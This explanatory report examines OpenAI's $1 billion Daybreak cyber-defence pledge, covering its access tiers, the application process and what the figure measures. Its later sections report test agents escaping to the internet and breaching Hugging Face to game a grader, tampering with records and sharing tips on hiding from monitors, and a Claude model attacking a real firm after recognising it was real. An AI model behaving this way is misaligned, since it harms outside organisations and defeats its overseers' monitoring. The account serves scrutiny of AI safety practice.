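# How OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak for Frontline Defenders pledge was received

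## What OpenAI pledged

Daybreak for Frontline Defenders is a pledge by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to provide $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber-defence models, along with training and technical support. It is for organisations that run essential services on small security budgets: water and power utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers. OpenAI announced it on 3 September 2026, when it was about to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

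Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the pledge while hosting 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Axios' earlier preview, *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026), described the expected guests as enterprise security leaders and chief information security officers from Fortune 100 companies. That guest list suggests that most attendees came from the kind of company the pledge is not intended for.

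A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't mean to allow, such as changing a setting without logging in. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects a machine only after someone installs it there. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and switchgear, as opposed to the office machines that handle email and billing. Credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's products. A utility can use them to have OpenAI's models read its code, but not to hire an engineer or buy a new firewall.

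### Daybreak and its two tiers

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026, before the pledge, to give vetted organisations models and tools for finding and fixing software weaknesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The main tool was Codex Security, which scans a codebase, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. At first, organisations had to request a scan or contact OpenAI's sales teams to get access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*.

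In June the company widened the programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced a new version of Codex Security and a scheme for security firms to build the models into their products. It also introduced Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits in which expert researchers help open-source maintainers fix reported flaws. OpenAI reasoned that AI had made vulnerabilities so easy to find that patching them had become the bottleneck.

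The two tiers date from 10 August. They exist because a defender and an intruder often ask a model for the same thing. OpenAI's ordinary products carry filters that screen requests about cybersecurity, and the filters stop some legitimate work along with the misuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two ways around this for approved users:

- Daybreak Blue gives access to OpenAI's mainline models (GPT-5.6 Sol at the time) without those filters. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to an incident and checking that a patch works.
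- Daybreak Red gives access to specialised cyber models, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people whose authorised work includes building exploits or attacking a system to test it.

Even with the filters removed, the model keeps the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. OpenAI ran an internal test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests in its ordinary form and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue is therefore barely more permissive than the public product on the most dangerous kinds of request, and anything it adds must be in more routine work.

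A small utility probably loses little by starting there. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another of OpenAI's internal tests, in which a model must find and report vulnerabilities in a codebase. OpenAI thinks this is because the specialised model sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

Both tiers are open only to approved individuals and organisations, and only for work they are authorised to do. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and asks for legal attestations. From 1 September, it also required every individual account to use a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the pledge, reports that the programme includes thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Because the 2,000 includes workspaces, the number of separate organisations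 may be lower. The users that OpenAI named were cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement, none of which is on the pledge's priority list.

### The parts of the announcement

OpenAI said it wants recipients to use up the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027, because of what it calls the defender's window. It argues that companies still control who can use the most capable models, but that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up. Until they do, it says, defenders can search their own systems with better tools than most attackers have. OpenAI had made the same case a week earlier in an open letter with more than 150 other organisations.

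The United States comes first. OpenAI put all of its work on American essential services under the name Daybreak for America, and there it gives priority to:

- operators of water and wastewater systems
- operators of electric grids
- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
- nonprofits
- open-source maintainers
- other organisations with limited security resources

The suggested uses are reviewing old code, analysing suspicious activity, finding and confirming vulnerabilities, ranking them, and developing and testing fixes.

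OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help to states and utilities affected by the July attacks on US water systems. The company said teams used this support to review code and system settings and to confirm fixes while the water kept running. It did not say how many utilities took part.

OpenAI had also begun to hold meetings for utilities. The second, in the week of the pledge, drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and OpenAI said they serve more than half of the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure is based on the utilities that came to a meeting, so it doesn't show how many use Daybreak.

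The most concrete part of the announcement is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a division of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. MS-ISAC shares threat warnings and security help among thousands of American public organisations, including utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* reports that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ended its cooperative agreement with the nonprofit in 2025, so the pilot follows a cut in MS-ISAC's federal support.

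OpenAI described the pilot mainly as training, with an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders getting Daybreak access, guided instruction and hands-on help with confirming findings, ranking them and coordinating repairs. The Center for Internet Security (2026) put more emphasis on testing whether the tools work. It said the pilot would include governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes, regions and levels of security experience, and would evaluate how far AI can help them detect risks and set priorities. It also said the pilot would produce guidance and recommendations for others. Cybersecurity Dive called it a six-month pilot, but neither partner gave its length or the number of organisations in the first group in its own announcement.

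The last part of the pledge concerns companies that sell security. Members of the Daybreak Defense Network, OpenAI's group of commercial partners, announced more than 35 products and services that use the Daybreak models. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) names Cisco and Okta among the partners. Under the rules OpenAI set out in August in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the approved partner keeps access to the model and the customer gets the partner's service. This could suit a utility with nobody to run the tools, though OpenAI presented the products and services as a way to reach enterprises.

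### Other countries and the September follow-ups

OpenAI said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries in the coming weeks, but did not name any. By late June it had already agreed partnerships for access to its cyber models with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union. On 23 September OpenAI said it would offer Daybreak to Ukraine's government, through the Ministry of Digital Transformation, to help defend civilian infrastructure.

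A week after the pledge, a separate deal gave American public bodies another way to get Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced terms with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, that run from October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI extended the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. It will approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price, and those entities can ask for Daybreak Red at full price. A county government can therefore apply for credits and wait for an answer, or get verified and pay half price for Blue with approval assured. A community bank or an investor-owned power company can apply for credits but doesn't qualify for the government terms.

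### How an organisation applies

Organisations apply for credits through a web form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Applicants describe what they protect and how credits could help their team find, rank and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI tells them to leave out confidential information and details of actual flaws, which could help attackers.

Submitting the form is only an expression of interest. OpenAI states on the form that a submission does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access, partner services or any particular timeline. Mboizi reports that anyone seeking access to the models must also be willing to provide extended personal identifying information, which OpenAI describes as a protection against misuse.

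After an organisation is approved, an administrator there still has to enable Daybreak for a particular project and then enable the specific model, according to OpenAI's help pages for developers. Someone then has to create a new access key, or refresh the old one, before the change takes effect. These steps are not hard for a software company, but a utility needs someone on staff who knows what an access key is.

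### From old code to a tested fix

Suppose a small-town water utility gets its credits. Years ago an employee wrote a program that collects the water levels in the town's tanks, shows them on a web page and lets operators change the level at which a pump starts. The program runs on an office server, but it sends the pump settings to controllers at the pumping station, which are operational technology. The employee has retired, but the utility still has the code, and one IT technician looks after it.

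OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* and its slide deck for managers, *Defense Factory playbook*, describe a sequence of stages for such work, based on how OpenAI searches its own systems. For the tank program, the sequence would run roughly as follows.

1. **Inventory.** AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, draw up a list of the utility's systems and of who is responsible for each. They notice that anyone on the internet can reach the tank program's web page.
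2. **Discovery.** A model reads the code alongside a short description of what an attacker might want. It returns a list of suspected flaws. One of them is that the page for changing the pump level never checks whether the visitor has logged in.
3. **Validation.** The technician sets up a copy of the program with no connection to the real pumps. An agent sends the copy a request without logging in, and the pump level changes, so the flaw is real. OpenAI counts a vulnerability as validated only when there is evidence of this kind. Reasoning from the code is not enough.
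4. **Ownership.** Somebody has to be responsible for the repair. At this utility that is the technician again.
5. **Patch.** An agent writes a few lines that add the missing check, then tests them on the copy. The request without a login now fails. An operator who logs in can still change the level, so the repair hasn't broken the job that the program is there to do.
6. **Review and installation.** The technician reads the patch and the evidence, decides whether to accept it, and picks a time to install it on the live server.
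7. **Retest.** Someone repeats the original check against the live program, to make sure that the fix is running there.

Nearly all of this is ordinary Daybreak Blue work. The utility would need Red only if it wanted a specialist to build a full attack on its own systems.

Much of the sorting happens during validation. When OpenAI ran the process on its own systems, it identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in a running copy. A finding that agents can't reproduce may still be a real flaw, because the copy is sometimes faulty. OpenAI's teams had to work through missing components and configuration differences before they could tell a harmless finding from a test that had not run properly. The same problem is likely with an old program whose author has retired.

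The retest also matters because OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some patches its engineers had accepted into the code were not running on its machines. In its outline of the process, the company still describes the automatic retest of a live system as a proposed custom integration, so the utility or a contractor would have to build it or retest by hand.

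## What the $1 billion figure measures

The water utility with the old tank program would receive its share of the $1 billion as use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI sets the dollar value of that use. The size of the pledge therefore depends on OpenAI's valuation method, which the company has only partly explained.

Suppose a county uses an amount of Daybreak Blue that OpenAI normally sells for $100,000. OpenAI could mean any of these when it puts a figure on its help:

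- Cash granted: money the county could spend as it liked. In this case there is none.
- Credits at list price: what the same use would cost a customer who paid in full, so $100,000.
- The discount: the list price minus whatever the county pays. If the county pays nothing, the discount is also $100,000. If it pays half, the discount is $50,000.
- OpenAI's cost of supplying the service: computing, plus the time of any staff who help the county. This could be well under $100,000.

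### What OpenAI's wording supports

The best-supported reading is that the $1 billion measures Daybreak credits at list price, though OpenAI has not said so explicitly. OpenAI did not promise cash in the announcement. It committed "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access" and said it wanted defenders to consume it within six months, wording that fits credits. The application form is for "Daybreak access credits", and by the start of November OpenAI was advertising the offer on its programme page as $1 billion in Daybreak credits.

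It is unclear what the $1 billion measures, partly because "subsidized" doesn't have to mean free. When OpenAI offered up to $1 million of help after the attacks on water systems, it specified no-cost credits. It did not repeat "no-cost" for the $1 billion, and it gave no discount rate. If recipients have to pay something, the $1 billion could be the list value of everything they use or only the part of the bill that OpenAI waives.

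It is also unclear what the $1 billion includes. The announcement first describes it as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships. Further down, the $1 billion is for access alone, and training and technical help are listed separately. OpenAI used the broader description again a week later.

The split matters because training and support require staff time. Suppose a tenth of the billion went to support and a specialist costs OpenAI $200,000 a year. That would pay for 1,000 specialists for six months, and a utility with a single technician might value their help more than the credits. If support comes on top of the billion, or makes up very little of it, there may be far fewer specialists. OpenAI's programme page likewise lists $17 million in "API credits and direct support" for open-source security without a breakdown.

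### How reporters described the sum

Some coverage treated the pledge as spending. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* opened by reporting that OpenAI had pledged to spend $1 billion on subsidising access. *OpenAI's $1B Daybreak Initiative* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Security Arsenal, said cyber defence was about to get funding on the scale of a national government programme. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, suggests money, but the article explains that defenders apply for credits to spend on AI use.

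Other reporters were more careful. Help Net Security described the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* said in its subheading that the pledge consisted of credits, access and training "rather than cash". It also complained that OpenAI had not explained what discount the $1 billion represents. Without a list price for comparison, the article argued, readers can judge the size of the gesture but not the benefit. According to Security Arsenal, the trade publication SecurityWeek had similarly found that OpenAI disclosed few specifics on pricing, eligibility or the tools.

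The Next Web was right about the discount, which OpenAI had not given. But a list price did exist.

### What a dollar of credit buys

OpenAI charges for its models by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than an English word. A week before the pledge, it listed Daybreak Blue at $4 per million tokens the model reads and $20 per million it writes, and Daybreak Red at $12.50 and $75. If OpenAI deducts credits at these prices, as would be usual, readers can estimate what the $1 billion buys.

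A job in which an agent reads 10 million tokens, going over the same code many times, and writes 1 million would cost $60 on Daybreak Blue ($40 for reading and $20 for writing) and $200 on Daybreak Red. These volumes are hypothetical, and a long investigation could use far more tokens. It could also cost less per token, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal reading price for text it has stored from an earlier request.

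However, the list price can change during the six months. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Daybreak Blue, had a promotional price that OpenAI promised to keep until at least 21 November. OpenAI also said that when it moves Daybreak to newer models, it will adjust the price to match.

In late September OpenAI was still using GPT-5.6 Sol for Daybreak Blue, but its price list now included two newer models at very different prices. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. Counting only input tokens, $1 billion buys 250 trillion at the Blue price, but would buy 500 trillion if Blue moved to GPT-6 Sol and 100 trillion if it moved to Astra. OpenAI could therefore change the amount of use on offer by a factor of five without changing the headline figure. More tokens wouldn't necessarily mean more protection, since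 a stronger model might find problems in one pass that a cheaper one would miss in several.

### The billion divided up

If the whole $1 billion is free credits at list price, spread evenly over six months, it comes to about $167 million a month.

If the 2,000 organisations and workspaces already in Daybreak shared the credits equally, each would get $500,000. The Next Web proposed judging the programme by whether it grows from 2,000 organisations to 20,000, in which case an equal share would be $50,000. Neither figure is a forecast, because OpenAI has not said how many organisations it expects to support, and those already using Daybreak may not qualify for the subsidy.

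At $60 a job, $50,000 pays for about 830 jobs, or four to five a day for six months. A town with a handful of programs might have trouble using that much, let alone $500,000. A regional bank or a large power company has far more software to search and could use it more easily. So an equal split is unlikely, and if OpenAI wants the billion used by March, the quickest way is to approve some heavy users. That would fit poorly with the aim of reaching the organisations with the fewest resources.

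Unused credits cost OpenAI almost nothing. If recipients used 30% of the credits by March, they would have received $300 million of service at list price. At the start of November, OpenAI was still advertising the full $1 billion on its programme page, which did not show how much defenders had claimed or used.

### What it might cost OpenAI

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the cost of supplying Daybreak, so the table below uses three assumed ratios of cost to list price. It includes only the direct cost of the service, minus anything recipients pay.

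| Assumed cost to OpenAI per $1 of use at list price | $1 billion of use, free to recipients | $1 billion of use, recipients pay half | $1 billion of discounts, recipients pay half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | OpenAI is down $250 million | OpenAI is up $250 million | OpenAI is up $500 million |
| 50 cents | down $500 million | breaks even | breaks even |
| 75 cents | down $750 million | down $250 million | down $500 million |

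In the last column, recipients pay $1 billion for service with a list price of $2 billion. At 25 cents per dollar of list price, supplying that service costs OpenAI $500 million, so the company takes in $500 million more than it spends while truthfully reporting $1 billion in discounts.

The direct cost can also be misleading. If OpenAI is short of computing capacity and turns away paying customers to serve water utilities, it gives up close to the full list price, however cheap the computing is. But many of these utilities would never have bought Daybreak, so OpenAI loses no sale by giving it to them.

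A utility that needs its code searched gets the same search whether OpenAI spends 25 cents or 75 cents for each dollar it pledged. The cost does affect how much OpenAI is giving up, and a headline that uses the word "spend" implies a figure that the company hasn't provided.

### Whether the government discount counts

The discounts that OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA) on 10 September make it harder to tell what the $1 billion includes. OpenAI wrote that the agreement "builds upon" the $1 billion pledge but did not say whether the discounts count towards it. GSA described a 50% discount on token use, with no minimum order, and mentioned neither Daybreak nor the pledge.

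Governments that buy on these terms are customers, and OpenAI's page for public-sector buyers describes the programme as "agency-funded", meaning that each agency places and pays for its own order. If OpenAI counted these discounts, every $100 million that governments spent on Daybreak Blue would add $100 million to OpenAI's total. The effect would be limited, because only about the first five of the agreement's 27 months fall within the six-month target for the pledge.

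Under the same agreement, OpenAI waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month and estimated that about 23 million public-sector workers were eligible. If all of them signed up for the full 27 months, the waived fees would total $9.3 billion. For one million users, which is closer to the number of government employees who already had ChatGPT, the total would be $405 million. OpenAI didn't advertise either figure, but it could have reached both by valuing the waived fees at list price.

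GSA publishes a similar kind of total for OneGov, its programme for negotiating government-wide deals with technology companies. It puts the savings at about $1.68 billion, of which roughly $1.4 billion comes from AI agreements. These savings are presumably the difference between what agencies paid and what they would otherwise have paid, so the total depends on the starting price and on whether agencies would have bought as much without the discount. If OpenAI's $1 billion includes the GSA discounts, that part has the same weakness.

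### Two sums of a known kind

OpenAI's rival Anthropic had already presented a similar commitment more clearly. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a group of companies and software organisations would get early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and, separately, $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It also published the price participants would pay after the credits ended, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

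The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* gives the same breakdown of the donations, with $2.5 million going through the foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Readers can therefore see that cash made up a small share of the combined sum, about 4%.

OpenAI's pledge is ten times the size of Anthropic's in dollars of credit, but the gap in usage may be much wider because a dollar of credit doesn't buy the same number of tokens from each company. If Anthropic valued its credits at the later price, its $100 million would cover 4 trillion input tokens. OpenAI's $1 billion would cover 80 trillion at the Daybreak Red price, about 20 times as many, or 250 trillion at the Blue price, about 62 times as many. These ratios don't measure how much security each company is offering, since the models differ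 in skill.

Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, all of which could have paid for the service themselves and might have done so without credits. OpenAI aimed its credits at organisations that mostly could not pay. A credit given to a small water utility, for example, probably pays for a search that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI's credits could therefore do more per dollar than Anthropic's, provided they reach the organisations on the priority list.

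The closest publicly funded match is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. Congress also gave it $1 billion, in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, but spread the money over four fiscal years, an average of $250 million a year. OpenAI's pledge works out at $167 million a month, nominally eight times that rate. But the federal programme pays for planning, staff, equipment and training, and state and local governments can choose their own suppliers. A county could therefore put a federal grant towards an engineer or a firewall, which Daybreak credits can't buy.

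## The safety record behind the scrutiny

The phrase "AI safety scrutiny" comes from the headline of The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That Reuters story mentioned the breach at Hugging Face, similar trouble at Anthropic, a slowdown in OpenAI's research and the release of Astra. These events raise three different concerns, all of which people call "safety":

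- **Misuse.** An attacker asks a model for help, and the model gives it.
- **Models acting outside their instructions.** Nobody asks for an attack, but a model carries one out while working on something else. Researchers call this misalignment.
- **OpenAI's own judgement.** This covers whether the company contains its models, notices when something goes wrong, tells people promptly and holds a model back when it should.

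### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working exploit. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it left out the filters that normally block such requests. It ran the test in a closed environment without direct internet access.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. They got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in.

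Between 10 and 13 July the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services. Separately, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

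Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The agents gained nothing from the break-in, even on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the answer they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

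The breach was a case of models acting outside their instructions, since no attacker was directing them and nobody at OpenAI told them to enter Hugging Face. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued. The breach is only indirectly relevant to misuse, because it shows what someone who wanted to cause harm could do with the same skills.

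An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Daybreak Blue, also took part, running code on a Hugging Face server and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI argues that the version it sells would have behaved differently. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its commercial coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in the test. OpenAI also found that its cyber filters would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But approved users of Daybreak Blue work without those filters, so OpenAI has to rely on its other safeguards for them.

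### The reported attempt to hide it

Reuters reported that the agent "attempted to hide its actions". OpenAI's technical report supports the narrower claim that some models tried to alter the record of their work so that the automated grader would not notice they had cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. OpenAI also found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers, and the models openly described what they were doing in their reasoning.

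This was still deception, but OpenAI's evidence is mostly about cheating on a test. A reader of the Reuters sentence might instead picture an intruder hiding its activity from a security team.

### What OpenAI missed

The breach reflects on OpenAI's judgement because the company had several chances to stop it or recognise it sooner:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
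- On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test and to the message board. The on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service and knocked it out. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it, and said it had reported it to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
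- On 19 July another alert prompted an investigation. OpenAI connected its own agents to the breach on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It added that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. That makes the mistake easier to understand, but it means that information one part of the company had in May did not reach the people who needed it in July.

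### How the two companies and their critics responded

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the work, which is the problem Daybreak Blue exists to solve. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders.

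OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, shut down the research model and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman dodged journalists' questions about the breach at a media round table in July, six weeks before he announced the pledge. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems.

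OpenAI also brought in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved, and it set the terms of their review. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach, left out the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems and gave the researchers only a few days on site. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. More generally, David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and so have a reason not to upset them.

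The criticism of the review is fair, but OpenAI published a lot of embarrassing information about itself. The public knows about the May sighting and the 27 June decision because OpenAI disclosed them.

### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

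Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, it did have access. The three models reacted differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
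- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had considered whether this was the real internet and concluded that it was not.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped by itself when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had a false description of its surroundings and did not have to break out of anything. This defence is reasonable for the second and third cases but weaker for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after identifying the system as real.

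The comparison on judgement is also mixed. Anthropic searched for and found incidents that the affected organisations had not reported to it, but only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic's findings suggest that the breach reflects a problem with how the industry tests powerful models more than a failure peculiar to OpenAI, though they don't excuse the alerts that OpenAI missed.

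### The August slowdown

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August, the breach and Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

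OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for the results. The pause applied to the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

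OpenAI had traced part of the July behaviour to this stage of training. Some models had earned good scores by going outside the limits of a task, and those scores had reinforced the behaviour.

During the slowdown, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training and testing run where models could use tools. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a top-severity alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

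Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to publicly slow a model because of cyber concerns. The decision is some evidence of good judgement, since the company accepted delays and extra costs.

But the slowdown was limited. Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 18 August that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two weeks had begun, and that its officials acknowledged open questions about how well one of the main remedies, monitoring a model's written reasoning, would work. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, so by the day of the pledge only some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

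### GPT-6 Astra

None of the events so far involved an outside attacker using OpenAI's models. Astra brought misuse to the front. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, classed it as the company's first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. A model meets that threshold if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help
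- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal

The threshold measures only what a model can do, so a model can meet it and still behave well. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks and reported results for each. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests even when users try to trick it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and account checks to catch attempts that Astra doesn't refuse.

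To test for misalignment, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting but off-limits targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on the behaviour behind the breach, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour because OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood.

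OpenAI also added monitoring that can halt a task when Astra appears to be exceeding its authority, and warned customers that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitoring. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to try.

OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue later. A water utility approved for Daybreak Blue in the first weeks of the pledge would still have received GPT-5.6 Sol.

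OpenAI correctly said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, but the separation is less complete than this suggests. According to OpenAI's technical report, a different internal model from the same family as Astra, with different later training, had gained administrator access in the company's own research systems without permission on 19 July. OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and released it six weeks after disclosing the breach, so the release tested the company's judgement as well as its safeguards.

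### What followed the pledge

The questions about disclosure got worse the day after the pledge, when Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known about another incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, as a message board. Nolan reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors.

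Anyone can edit the wiki, so this was a much smaller security matter than the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI's silence about it hurt the company. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees and said it had treated the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that OpenAI had signed one, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

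Fortune (2026) reported that by 9 September independent researchers had linked more websites to agents that OpenAI seemed to have built. The same day, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter to OpenAI that raised the wider activity and the limits on the outside review.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

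These faults are forms of misalignment and only partly concern cyber risk. The July breach also began with models exceeding their tasks, but the reported problem with GPT-6.1 was not that it would help attackers. The decision to hold the model back also counts in favour of OpenAI's judgement, because this time the company found the problem in testing.

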